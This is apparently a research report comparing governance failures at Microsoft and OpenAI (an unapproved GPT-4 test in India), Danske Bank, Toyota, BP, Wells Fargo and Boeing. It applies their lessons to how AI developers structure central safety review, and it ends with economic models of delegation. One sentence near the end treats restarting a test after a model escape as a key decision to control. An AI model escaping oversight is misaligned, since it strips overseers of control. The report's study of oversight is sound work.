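The allegation became public in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing (Platformer, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied it, telling the newspaper that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4.

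Microsoft later confirmed that it had used the model. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker article but does not quote the company's statement, so the date is uncertain. It does not report that Microsoft admitted bypassing the board.

The denial may have been an honest mistake. In 2023 Microsoft told the news site Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. A spokesman could have confused one test with another, or relied on colleagues who did not know which model Bing had been using. If so, the company's central staff still had a poor record of the test more than a year later. Alternatively, someone at Microsoft may have known the denial was wrong and let it stand.

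OpenAI's part is also unclear. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI had advised against the test, but that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Perhaps the people who gave the advice never learned that Microsoft had ignored it, or perhaps "leadership" means the board. The directors do seem to have found out late. Chief executive Sam Altman did not mention the test at a board meeting, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025), which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, gives a similar account and adds that this was the first time the model had run outside OpenAI's controlled environment.

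The directors had trouble learning what the joint board had approved, even when Altman told them. In the winter of 2022, he said the joint board had cleared three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's book. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had cleared only one. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

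The same trial raised doubts about whether OpenAI itself always used the review process. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a deployment-safety review, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman's statement was false and that he had released the model without a review. The lawyer's account calls for some caution because Musk was suing OpenAI. If it is right, both OpenAI and Microsoft treated a safety review as optional at some point.

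A refusal by the joint board would work only if the people running Bing asked for approval and accepted the answer, because Microsoft already had the model and controlled Bing. OpenAI's main remedy would have been a dispute with its largest investor. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

A complaint from India also shows how a company can miss a regional warning. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) reports that a user there told Microsoft in November 2022 that its chatbot was behaving badly, and that the support staff did not recognise the problem. Three months later the new Bing alarmed users elsewhere with similar behaviour. There is no evidence that this user was talking to GPT-4, and Microsoft says that what it learned in India informed the later product. But support staff are unlikely to connect a strange complaint to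 an experiment they have not been told about.

None of these accounts shows that Microsoft's Indian subsidiary decided to run the test. The Bing team may have decided this in the United States and chosen India only as the test site. If so, the case is more an example of a product division exposing people in one region to a risk its partner had not approved than of a regional unit with too much independence.

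### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired its Estonian business in 2007 when it bought Finland's Sampo Bank. From then until 2015, about €200 billion belonging to customers from outside Estonia passed through the branch. Danske hired the law firm Bruun & Hjejle to investigate, and the firm published its findings in *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018). The firm expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *EBA examines Danish and Estonian AML supervision of Danske Bank*. This is weaker than the common claim that criminals laundered €200 billion.

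The investigators collected data on 87 million payments. They examined about 10,000 customers in the specially managed Non-Resident Portfolio and another 5,000 outside it, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The business peaked in 2013, when the branch may have handled up to €26 billion of non-residents' money, according to a separate consultants' study reported in bne IntelliNews' *New report alleges Danske Bank’s Estonian branch handled up to €26bn* (2018). In 2012, Russian customers made up 8% of the branch's customers but generated 35% of its profit.

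Bruun & Hjejle describe several reasons why headquarters in Copenhagen could not see what the branch was doing:

- **Computer systems.** The branch kept its own. Danske had planned to move its Baltic business onto the group's system but gave up in 2008 because of the cost, so the group's ordinary monitoring of customers and payments did not cover Estonia.
- **Language.** Staff wrote many of the documents, including information about customers, in Estonian or Russian. A Danish auditor could not simply open a file and check it.
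- **Control staff.** The local employees who were supposed to check the business were not independent enough of the people who ran it. The investigators also suspected that some employees had helped customers break the rules.

Danske's Executive Board had formal authority over the Estonian branch throughout, but local managers held much of the real authority because headquarters depended on them for most of what it knew about the branch. Headquarters could have sent more of its own people to check on the branch. Researchers have since tried to measure the effects of doing this in other companies.

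But it also had warnings from people outside the branch's management. Eesti Pank, Estonia's central bank, lists five years in which the country's financial supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, told the Danish authorities what it had found. The table combines these with other warnings.

| Date | Warning | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Finantsinspektsioon found serious shortcomings in the branch's checks on money laundering | The branch and the Danish authorities |
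| 2007 | Russia's central bank warned of possible tax evasion and money laundering | Headquarters, through the Danish supervisor |
| 2009 and 2012 | Finantsinspektsioon reported further findings | The Danish authorities |
| July 2013 | One of two banks that handled the branch's dollar payments stopped doing so because of its non-resident customers | Danske Bank |
| December 2013 | An employee reported misconduct at the branch | Headquarters |
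| 2013 and 2014 | Finantsinspektsioon reported further findings | The Danish authorities |

The Estonian branch's foreign systems and languages can explain why headquarters in Copenhagen did not discover the suspicious payments by itself, but they are a poor excuse for neglecting a warning it received. Once the bank's internal auditors had confirmed serious problems in early 2014, the main failure was slow action rather than a lack of information. Danske did not close the portfolio until 2015, after Finantsinspektsioon had ordered it to act.

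Part of the problem was at Danske's head office. From the end of 2012 until November 2013, the bank had nobody in the legally required post of person responsible for preventing money laundering, so a warning in those months had no obvious recipient. The Executive Board did reject the idea when employees considered starting a similar business with non-residents in Lithuania. Senior managers apparently found it easier to refuse a risky new business than to close an existing one that was making money.

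Danske Bank puts much of the blame on the branch, saying it paid too little attention to the rules. Kilvar Kessler, the head of the Estonian supervisor, blamed the whole bank in Finantsinspektsioon's *The internal report of Danske is clear evidence* (2018), saying that its risk appetite and risk control were out of balance. Kessler also had an interest in where the blame fell, since the European Banking Authority later investigated the Estonian and Danish supervisors over the case. Kessler's account fits the dates better, because headquarters had enough information to act well before it did.

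### Toyota's recalls in North America

From 2009, Toyota recalled more than 12 million vehicles and paid almost $50 million in US penalties, according to Just Auto. Most of the recalls followed complaints of unintended acceleration. In April 2010 the company asked a panel of outside experts, led by former US transportation secretary Rodney Slater, to examine how it handled quality and safety.

*A Road Forward* (2011), the report of the Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel, concluded that Toyota kept too much control in Japan and gave its North American operations too little authority to deal with safety problems in the cars they sold. The panel, quoted by The Detroit Bureau, reasoned that a carmaker has to balance the savings from central control against the need to stay close to customers in different markets.

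Central control slowed decisions, and Toyota gave less weight to problems reported by customers, regulators and outside experts than to those its own staff found, according to Michigan Public (2011). Unlike Danske's problems, which were hidden in a foreign computer system, the American complaints about Toyota were visible, and regulators were openly raising the subject. But someone in North America who took the complaints seriously still had to persuade colleagues in Japan, who seem to have trusted the company's own information more.

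Toyota had also come to see American safety regulators as adversaries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toyota’s culture creates blind spots, safety panel reports* (2011). A company with that attitude may treat a regulator's question as an attack rather than as evidence about its cars.

The panel also found that responsibility for safety was too diffuse. "When everyone is responsible, no one is accountable," said panel member Brian O'Neill (Insurance Journal, 2011). Local autonomy would not fix this by itself. If the authority to order a recall moves from Japan to North America but it is still unclear who holds it, customers may wait just as long for a recall.

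The panel recommended that Toyota shift the balance "somewhat" towards local authority, not that it let each region run its own safety policy. Toyota said it had given its North American operations more freedom to order recalls before a regulator forced them to, allowed more time for safety tests during development and created the post of chief safety technology officer. It also appointed a North American director of quality.

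Automotive Fleet notes that Toyota had started some of these changes before the panel began work, so the report may have approved reforms more than it caused them. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm that investigates vehicle safety, dismissed the report as largely a rehash that went easy on Toyota. The panel worked for the company it was judging, but it published an unflattering conclusion. The report was written in the first year of the reforms, too early to show whether greater autonomy made recalls faster.

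### Why one region needed less freedom and the other more

At both Danske Bank and Toyota, people in the region had information that headquarters lacked or neglected. The main difference was what regional managers stood to gain by acting on it. The Estonian branch earned much of its profit from customers it should have turned away, and most of the harm from money laundering probably fell on people in other countries. Toyota's North American managers faced injured customers, angry regulators and bad press in their own market, so they had good reason to want a quick recall, even though recalls cost the company money.

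More freedom for the Estonian branch would therefore have been dangerous. Danske needed information to reach headquarters without depending on the managers it might embarrass. A shared computer system would have helped, as would control staff who reported to Copenhagen and could read Russian. Tighter control from Japan, on the other hand, would probably have made Toyota even slower. Its managers in North America needed the authority to act on a danger they could see without first persuading colleagues in Japan.

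The two remedies are compatible because they apply to different decisions. Toyota gave its regional managers more power to take cars off the road, but not the power to sell cars that engineers in Japan considered unsafe. Danske lacked control over whether a region could continue a risky business. A company could let a regional unit stop a product on its own but require central approval to start one or to continue after a serious warning.

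Under this arrangement, a regional manager may withdraw a product over a false alarm, and a manager with a sales target may never use the power. A right to stop payments would not have helped at the Estonian branch, which wanted to process them. The arrangement would still have suited the India test. Starting the test should have required the joint board's approval, and a worried employee in India could have had the right to halt it.

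### Regional units at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Recent accounts of AI developers' regional units are much less detailed. In a 2026 interview for Mint's *Microsoft says regulatory oversight of AI essential*, Sarah Bird, who leads Microsoft's work on responsible AI products, said the company had made its corporate AI policies "more high-level" so that engineering teams can develop the technology within each set of regulations. Microsoft's research laboratory in Bengaluru also plays a large part in discussions with the Indian government.

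Broad central rules leave more interpretation to the people applying them, which can help when laws and languages differ. They also make it harder for headquarters to notice when two regions have interpreted the same rule differently. Bird cautioned against too much localization, warning that advanced applications built only for a local context eventually fall behind. Her view is close to the balance the Toyota panel wanted, although she was talking mainly about innovation. She did not say whether anyone in India could delay a launch there, and Microsoft's central product reviews presumably still apply.

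Meta's Irish headquarters has a clearer role because it continued to make decisions about European products when the company automated its risk reviews elsewhere. It is not known whether the Irish staff have ever blocked an AI product.

Among companies with Chinese owners, the best example concerns personal data rather than model safety. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok, whose parent ByteDance also develops AI models, €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China. During the inquiry, TikTok had told the commission that it did not store this data on servers in China. It discovered in February 2025 that it had stored a limited amount there, and told the commission in April. The company's European representatives had therefore given a regulator false assurances about systems elsewhere in the group, whether or not they could have checked them.

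None of these recent accounts describes a regional unit stopping an AI model, or trying and failing to stop one. They contain too little detail to show whether AI developers' regional units are more like Danske's branch or Toyota's North American operations, and the answer may differ between regions of the same company.

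## BP, Wells Fargo and Boeing: moving control from divisions to the centre

Just as Danske Bank and Toyota had to decide how much power to give a region, BP, Wells Fargo and Boeing had to decide how much to give their business units. All three let the units run much of their own safety or risk work, suffered a serious failure and then moved control towards the centre. Investigators have described the failures in detail, and the companies have had years to find out how far a new reporting line solves the problem.

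### What the Baker panel found at BP's refineries

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, later blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the company. It also urged BP to commission an independent review of how its managers oversaw safety. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker, interviewed more than 700 people and examined all five of BP's American refineries. BP paid for the review, and its terms barred the panel from assigning blame for the explosion.

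BP ran its refineries through a long chain of delegation. The board delegated operations to the chief executive, who delegated refining to the head of the Refining and Marketing division. Two more levels separated the division head from each refinery manager. Refinery managers had great freedom, and John Browne, the chief executive, wanted them to be "entrepreneurs, not bureaucrats". The panel found the system logical in theory, but in practice it was often unclear who was responsible for what. There were also few independent checks, so one bad working relationship anywhere in the chain could stop reports of a problem from going further up.

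BP also gave refinery managers the wrong safety targets. Until 2005 their business plans contained detailed financial goals but only two safety measures, both counts of worker injuries. Injury counts mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, depends on work such as inspection and maintenance. A manager who cut spending on inspections could meet every target for years before an explosion. BP mistook its improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe.

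Safety reports lost detail as they moved up the company. Each refinery manager wrote an annual report, which staff combined with reports from other refineries and then with those from other businesses. The version that reached the head of Refining and Marketing no longer showed individual refineries. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks increased at the Toledo refinery, overdue inspections increased at Whiting, and reports from Texas City described worsening equipment. The panel concluded that senior executives either did not receive this information or did not appreciate what it meant. For 2003, a board committee instead read that major incidents involving equipment had fallen from 63 to 37 across the company. The panel objected that such incidents are too rare for a one-year change to mean much.

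Yet the board committee had some information, so poor visibility explains only part of the failure, as at Danske Bank. Its report for 2002 included a promise that central staff would monitor leaks and overdue inspections, but later reports did not give the results, and the committee apparently did not insist on them. The report for 2004 recorded "no material improvement" in the widespread tolerance of people breaking basic safety rules.

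BP also had an earlier warning in 2000, when three serious incidents occurred at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland. A company task force found that pressure to cut costs had discouraged staff from asking the right questions, until they stopped asking. BP wrote new standards in response but did too little to confirm that its other refineries applied the lessons. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, the corporate vice president for health and safety issued standards but had no part in checking whether sites met them. The process safety manager at Texas City had no reporting link to that vice president.

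The Baker panel found that BP's corporate managers had imposed so many initiatives that refinery staff were overloaded, which may have made the refineries less safe. Yet headquarters checked little of what mattered most. A company that centralises could make the same mistake by adding forms and reviews without giving anyone the time or power to act on them.

The panel's recommendations left refinery managers responsible for safety. It wanted BP to make safe operation their first duty and to tie a significant part of their pay to it. It also proposed a senior process safety leader for the American refineries. The chief process safety specialist at each site would report to both this leader and the refinery manager. An independent monitor would report to the board for at least five years on whether BP was carrying out the recommendations.

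### The safety division BP created after Deepwater Horizon

BP's reforms were slow. In 2009 American workplace regulators fined the company $87 million for failing to fix safety problems identified after the Texas City explosion, according to Offshore Engineer's *Macondo mess triggers BP shakeup*. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and injured 17. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists corporate governance among the key issues in the accident.

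The rig was working for BP's exploration and production business, which the Baker panel had not examined. The disaster is therefore weak evidence against the panel's recommendations, and better evidence that BP had not spread the lessons of Texas City to its other divisions, just as it had not after Grangemouth.

In September 2010 BP announced a new division called Safety and Operational Risk. Its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to the incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, according to SHP's *BP launches new safety unit* (2010). The division set common standards, audited compliance and placed its own experts in BP's refineries and exploration projects. It could also intervene in any of BP's technical activities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP sets up safety division restructures upstream*.

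The main change was the right to intervene. BP had already appointed a central safety chief after Texas City. A spokesman quoted in Claims Journal's *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* (2010) said the new post was stronger because its holder would have representatives in every business unit who could step in when work fell below BP's standards. BP also began to review its bonuses, which critics said had rewarded managers for putting profit before safety. The new safety division was fully operational by June 2011, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011).

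It is hard to tell how much safer this made BP, because none of these accounts reports how often the division's experts intervened or whether a business unit ever successfully resisted them. BP has not had a third disaster on the same scale, but this is only modest evidence of success since, as the Baker panel warned, a site can go years without a major accident and still be dangerous.

### Hopkins's case for a separate reporting line

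Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, has written studies of both BP accidents. He argues that safety specialists should report through their own line to the chief executive, not to the managers whose work they check. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* (Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

If an engineer at an oil field reports to the field's manager and recommends an expensive precaution, the manager immediately weighs the advice against production and cost, and may reject it before any senior engineer has seen it. Hopkins believes this happened at BP before Deepwater Horizon and lowered the quality of its engineering decisions.

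Many companies try to solve this by giving the specialist two bosses. On an organisation chart, a solid line connects the specialist to the boss who sets goals and judges performance, and a dotted line connects them to a boss with less authority over them. Monteiro and colleagues argue that an equal balance between two bosses rarely lasts. Usually one of them chooses the specialist and decides on rewards, and the specialist learns to please that boss. If the local manager has the solid line, the central safety group becomes an adviser that the unit can ignore. Monteiro and colleagues want the solid line to run to the central group and the dotted line to the local manager. The Chemical Engineer (2024) makes the same case, adding that the specialists' performance reviews should not depend on satisfying business unit leaders.

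The Baker panel's joint reporting lines look vulnerable to this criticism. A process safety specialist who works in the refinery manager's building every day may come to treat the manager as their only boss, even though the organisation chart shows two.

Some of Hopkins's evidence comes from other industries. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators advised NASA to create an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical requirements. Before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the plant's owner, TEPCO, had left severe accidents off its central list of risks because a department at the plant was responsible for nuclear safety. TEPCO later set up a safety group that reported to its board.

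The most direct evidence is from fieldwork that Monteiro and colleagues carried out in 2016 and 2017 at an oil and gas company they do not name. Its safety managers reported to the heads of local units, with a dotted line to headquarters. The researchers describe several consequences:

- **Different answers to the same question.** Two production sites each lost the spare pump in a safety system. One site analysed the risk and paid for a temporary backup. The other filled in its forms, decided that nothing important had changed and carried on for almost two months, until the regulator shut it down.
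- **Local waivers.** The company's senior engineers revised a standard to require equipment that separates and burns off gas during one kind of work on wells. A local unit did not have enough of this equipment, so it did its own risk assessment and approved working without burning the gas. The case ended in an accident that severely injured two operators.
- **Shopping for advice.** When one group of central experts opposed what a unit wanted to do, its staff sometimes asked another group. The experts had to compare notes informally to avoid contradicting each other.

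The company could centralise when it chose to. In the same period, it made local human-resources managers report to headquarters, largely to standardise procedures and save money.

These examples make Hopkins's explanation plausible, but they do not show how much the reporting line matters. The researchers looked for harm from decentralisation at a company they already knew to be highly decentralised. They did not compare it with a centralised one, which might have had different kinds of accidents. The site that dealt properly with its broken pump also worked under the decentralised structure. Monteiro and colleagues accept that such structures can be safe, and claim only that they make it more likely that some unit will eventually make a careless decision. They also acknowledge the old criticism that overloaded senior managers in centralised companies decide slowly.

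A more serious objection is that managers may stop treating safety as their own job once someone else is responsible for it. A refinery manager controls staffing, maintenance and the pace of work every day, while a central expert sees only some of the decisions. If the manager assumes that anything the expert has not forbidden is safe, the refinery may become more dangerous. This is presumably why the Baker panel insisted that managers keep "ownership" of process safety.

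The second part of *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* responds to this objection by proposing experts who work inside each operating unit but report up an independent line. BP's post-2010 division follows this pattern. The manager still runs the site and has to keep it safe, while the expert can block specific dangerous steps. This largely answers the objection if the expert has a veto and the manager's pay still depends on safety. It is less convincing if the expert has to approve every routine decision, because the manager can then blame the expert for whatever goes wrong.

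### How Wells Fargo's board missed 5,300 dismissals

At Wells Fargo, an American bank, employees under pressure to meet sales goals sold customers accounts and cards they did not need, and sometimes opened accounts without permission. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for this between January 2011 and March 2016. Its board learned that total only in September 2016, when the bank settled with regulators and the city of Los Angeles.

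The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), issued by the independent directors of Wells Fargo's board, attributes the delay largely to the bank's structure. The directors' law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The firm found that the bank had long told the heads of its businesses to "run it like you own it", and that this freedom extended to risk management and human resources. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail division, called the Community Bank, disliked criticism and outside scrutiny. The division's chief risk officer reported to her and had only a secondary reporting line to the bank's central risk staff.

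Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer for all of Wells Fargo, could not order a division to change anything. He could only persuade its managers or take the matter to the chief executive and the board. The table shows how slowly the information moved.

| Date | What people in the bank knew | What the board heard |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | A regional executive told Loughlin that sales goals were unrealistic | Management had not identified sales practices as a significant risk |
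| October 2013 | Loughlin learned of dismissals in the Los Angeles area | No change |
| February 2014 | Newspaper articles had described the abuses in Los Angeles | Management listed sales practices as a "noteworthy risk" |
| April 2014 | Loughlin learned that the Community Bank had dismissed about 1,000 people in 2013 | Loughlin reported briefly on sales practices |
| May 2015 | The Community Bank had dismissed 1,327 people in 2014 alone | A presentation to the board's risk committee mentioned 230 dismissals, though the committee had asked for the division's total |
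| May 2016 | Dismissals had fallen to 960 in 2015 | The board's audit committee received accurate figures for 2014 and 2015 |
| September 2016 | Lawyers had agreed the settlements | The board learned of about 5,300 dismissals |

The reporting lines affected what people were willing to say. After the regional executive spoke to Loughlin, Tolstedt told the executive not to talk to him again and to "toe the line". Tolstedt and her risk officer also withheld the number of dismissals from the board. In 2013 the bank moved the risk officer's dotted line to Loughlin. He found the risk officer more open afterwards but never satisfactory, which fits Hopkins's view that a dotted line gives the centre little power.

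Other central departments each saw part of the problem. Human resources had records of the dismissals but no way to combine them. Lawyers handled individual claims, and auditors checked whether particular controls worked. The independent directors call this a "transactional" approach. Any of these departments might have noticed the problem from one simple statistic, the share of new accounts into which customers had put more than a trivial amount of money. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, which suggests that many customers did not want the accounts.

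However, some central staff knew enough to act. The bank's chief operational risk officer, who left around the end of 2013, knew of roughly 1,000 dismissals a year over sales practices and considered that low for a business of that size. Over five years, that rate gives almost exactly the total that later shocked the board. Many others thought the abuses were minor because they wrongly believed that customers had lost no money. A better reporting system would not have corrected this poor judgement.

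Giving Loughlin more authority might not have been enough either. He already had the right to go to the board, but he did not raise sales practices with it as a significant risk until early 2014. In his own review of 2013, he wrote that he "should have pushed harder". John Stumpf, the chief executive, was the bank's main advocate of both decentralisation and the sales strategy. A chief risk officer with the power to give orders would still have had to overrule one of the executives Stumpf most admired.

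The directors' account also calls for caution. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls the report only nominally independent. It notes that the directors released the report two weeks before a shareholder meeting, and that an influential adviser to investors had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw it. The four had an interest in showing that managers had misled them. The emails and dismissal figures are harder to dispute, and the directors admitted that they should have centralised risk management sooner and demanded more detailed plans. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) announced that the bank would replace four board members within the year.

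### From moving staff to satisfying the regulator

Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk employees from its divisions to the central risk organisation in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. The Community Bank's head of human resources began reporting to the central department instead of the head of the division. The bank also abolished sales goals for its retail products, which was probably at least as important, because the goals had created the pressure to cheat.

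Before Wells Fargo centralised risk management, many of its managers believed that leaving risk to the divisions had helped the bank survive the 2008 financial crisis. McKinsey reviewed the bank's risk organisation in 2013 and proposed stronger central oversight, but not full centralisation. The directors' conclusion that a strong central risk function works best relies partly on hindsight. Studies of other banks, discussed later, have tried to measure the effects of such a function.

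In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, concluded that Wells Fargo lacked an effective firm-wide risk framework. This gap had kept serious problems from reaching the board, according to the statement quoted in MinterEllison's *Wells Fargo to halt growth over governance issues*. The regulator barred the bank from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, Schroeder and LaCapra (2018) reported in *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*.

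The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after seven years and four months. By then Wells Fargo had improved its governance and outside reviewers had assessed the changes. The rest of the order stayed in force until 5 March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) said the work had "spanned nearly a decade". Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports that the order was the bank's last remaining public consent order, a settlement that requires a bank to correct its faults.

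Wells Fargo moved most of its risk staff to the centre within about a year, but took eight more years to persuade its regulator that the new system worked. Some of the delay may have been due to the regulator's caution or to problems elsewhere in the bank. Even so, a change in reporting lines is a poor measure of whether oversight has improved.

### Boeing's engineers and the missing bolts

Boeing adopted something close to Hopkins's structure in 2019, after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months and killed 346 people. In both crashes, automatic flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Before the restructuring, many Boeing engineers reported mainly to the leaders of business units, who also had to meet cost and schedule targets.

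In September 2019, on the advice of a board committee, Boeing announced that engineers throughout the company would report to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. An engineer who objected to a design would now have a boss whose main concern was engineering. Boeing also created a permanent safety committee of the board and a central product safety organisation, whose duties included investigating employees' complaints of undue pressure.

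On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to secure the panel had been missing since the aircraft left Boeing's factory. Workers there had opened the panel so that others could repair damaged rivets, but nobody made the required record of this, so inspectors had no prompt to check that the bolts were back in place. In its final findings in 2025, the board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and criticised the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, for ineffective oversight of the company.

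The accident began with factory work, not with a design that an engineer had questioned, so it does not show that the 2019 reform had failed engineers. But it does show that a reporting line can do little about a problem that nobody records, since the chief engineer could not have objected to the missing bolts without knowing that someone had removed them.

A panel of experts, convened by the FAA for a review that Congress ordered after the two crashes, raised doubts that relate more directly to the purpose of the reform. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. The panel reported in February 2024, but it had begun work well before the door-plug accident and did not investigate it.

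The expert panel examined the position of Boeing employees who check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference, which the panel considered an improvement. However, the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions on pay and on whom to lay off first. This supports Hopkins's emphasis on who controls rewards, and shows that a company can change its reporting lines without making its checkers fully independent.

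### What transfers to AI developers

The findings about reporting lines probably transfer best, because they concern employees and their bosses more than any particular technology. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk reports to the executive who builds the models and approves their release. Hopkins would presumably want the Director to report to Zuckerberg instead, with pay and promotion outside the laboratory's control. Wells Fargo's experience suggests that even this would not be enough if the chief executive were strongly committed to the project.

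BP counted injuries because they were easy to count, and missed the signs of a coming explosion. Managers at Microsoft and Google could likewise take false reassurance from their totals of reviews and tests. A board would learn more from results for each model and division, including overdue tests and safeguards that teams have waived, than from company-wide totals.

Hazards are less well understood in AI than in the oil industry. Oil companies have long known what happens when flammable gas escapes, so a central engineer can compare a site's plans with an established standard. AI developers still disagree about how to measure some of the dangers. A central reviewer may therefore know less than the researchers who trained the model and have no agreed standard to cite when challenging them. A separate reporting line would make that reviewer more independent but not better informed. This is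 a reason to place central experts inside the laboratory, as BP placed its experts inside refineries.

The older industries also had powerful outside regulators. One shut down the site with the broken pump, and the Federal Reserve limited Wells Fargo's growth until the bank met its conditions. Regulators were not always effective, as the FAA's record with Boeing shows, but they could impose penalties that a chief executive had to take seriously. AI developers have so far faced much less of this pressure, so their central safety staff depend more on the support of the executives they may need to oppose.

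Speed is another difference. BP needed about nine months to get its new division fully working, and Wells Fargo's reforms took most of a decade. In that time, a large AI developer may release several new models and hundreds of products and features that use them. Central experts could not examine each one as closely as an engineer examines a change to a refinery. They could still control the few decisions that could do the most harm, such as releasing a more capable model or restarting a test after an escape, and check a sample of the rest.

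Centralisation should be easier for an AI developer than for BP in one respect, because many AI products share one model. BP's five refineries had different equipment and habits, and headquarters had to understand each of them. A central team that finds a dangerous fault in a shared model can protect every product that uses it, provided the team has the authority to make every division install the fix.

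## What economic models of delegation predict

Economists have built mathematical models of when headquarters should make a decision itself and when it should leave the decision to a division. The models leave out most of what happened at BP, Wells Fargo and Boeing, but they focus on a problem those companies shared: decision-makers need information, and people's willingness to gather it and pass it on depends partly on who makes the decision.

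### Aghion and Tirole's model

Aghion and Tirole imagine that headquarters and a division must choose one of several projects that look alike at first. Some are so bad that neither side would choose a project at random. Each side can investigate, and the more effort it puts in, the more likely it is to learn how good every project is. If it fails, it learns nothing.

Headquarters and the division favour different projects. Headquarters gains B from its own favourite but, on average, only a share α of B from the division's. The division gains b from its own favourite and a share β of b from headquarters'. When α and β are close to 1, the two sides want nearly the same thing.

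The company cannot specify the right project in advance, but it can specify who will choose:

1. Headquarters either keeps formal authority or gives it to the division.
2. Both sides investigate.
3. The side without authority recommends a project if it has found one.
4. The side with authority picks its own favourite if it is informed, and otherwise follows the recommendation. If neither side is informed, nothing goes ahead.

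In the table, E is the chance that headquarters becomes informed and e is the chance that the division does. C(E) and c(e) are the costs of their efforts, and C′(E) and c′(e) are the rates at which those costs rise as E and e increase.

| | Headquarters decides | Division decides |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters' payoff | EB + (1 − E)eαB − C(E) | eαB + (1 − e)EB − C(E) |
| Division's payoff | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e) | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − c(e) |
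| Headquarters' effort | (1 − αe)B = C′(E) | (1 − e)B = C′(E) |
| Division's effort | (1 − E)b = c′(e) | (1 − βE)b = c′(e) |

In the top left formula, headquarters is informed with probability E and gains B. If headquarters is not informed but the division is, headquarters approves the division's favourite and gains αB. The formula then subtracts the cost of headquarters' effort.

The last two rows follow from the payoffs, because each side adds effort until the burden of a little more equals the benefit. Under central control, the division's work matters only when headquarters has failed to find an answer, so the division gains (1 − E)b from extra effort. Once headquarters can no longer overrule it, the division gains more, (1 − βE)b, and tries harder. Headquarters gains less from extra effort and tries less hard, because its knowledge is now useless whenever the division is informed.

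### A worked example

Suppose that B and b are both 1, that an effort of x costs x², and that each side gets 0.5 from the other's favourite. The marginal cost of effort is then 2x, so the effort conditions under central control are 1 − 0.5e = 2E and 1 − E = 2e, which give E = 0.43 and e = 0.29. Headquarters' payoff is 0.429 + (0.571 × 0.286 × 0.5) − 0.184, or about 0.327. The table compares this with delegation and with a case in which the two sides agree more closely.

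| Share from the other's favourite | Who decides | Chance headquarters is informed | Chance the division is informed | Headquarters' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Headquarters | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.327 |
| 0.5 | Division | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.296 |
| 0.9 | Headquarters | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.416 |
| 0.9 | Division | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.423 |

Headquarters should keep control when the share is below about 0.70 and delegate when it is above that. If the two sides agree completely, it makes no difference who decides.

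In both cases, headquarters knows less under delegation because it puts less effort into looking when it can do less with what it finds. Delegation can therefore reduce visibility even in a company whose divisions are completely honest.

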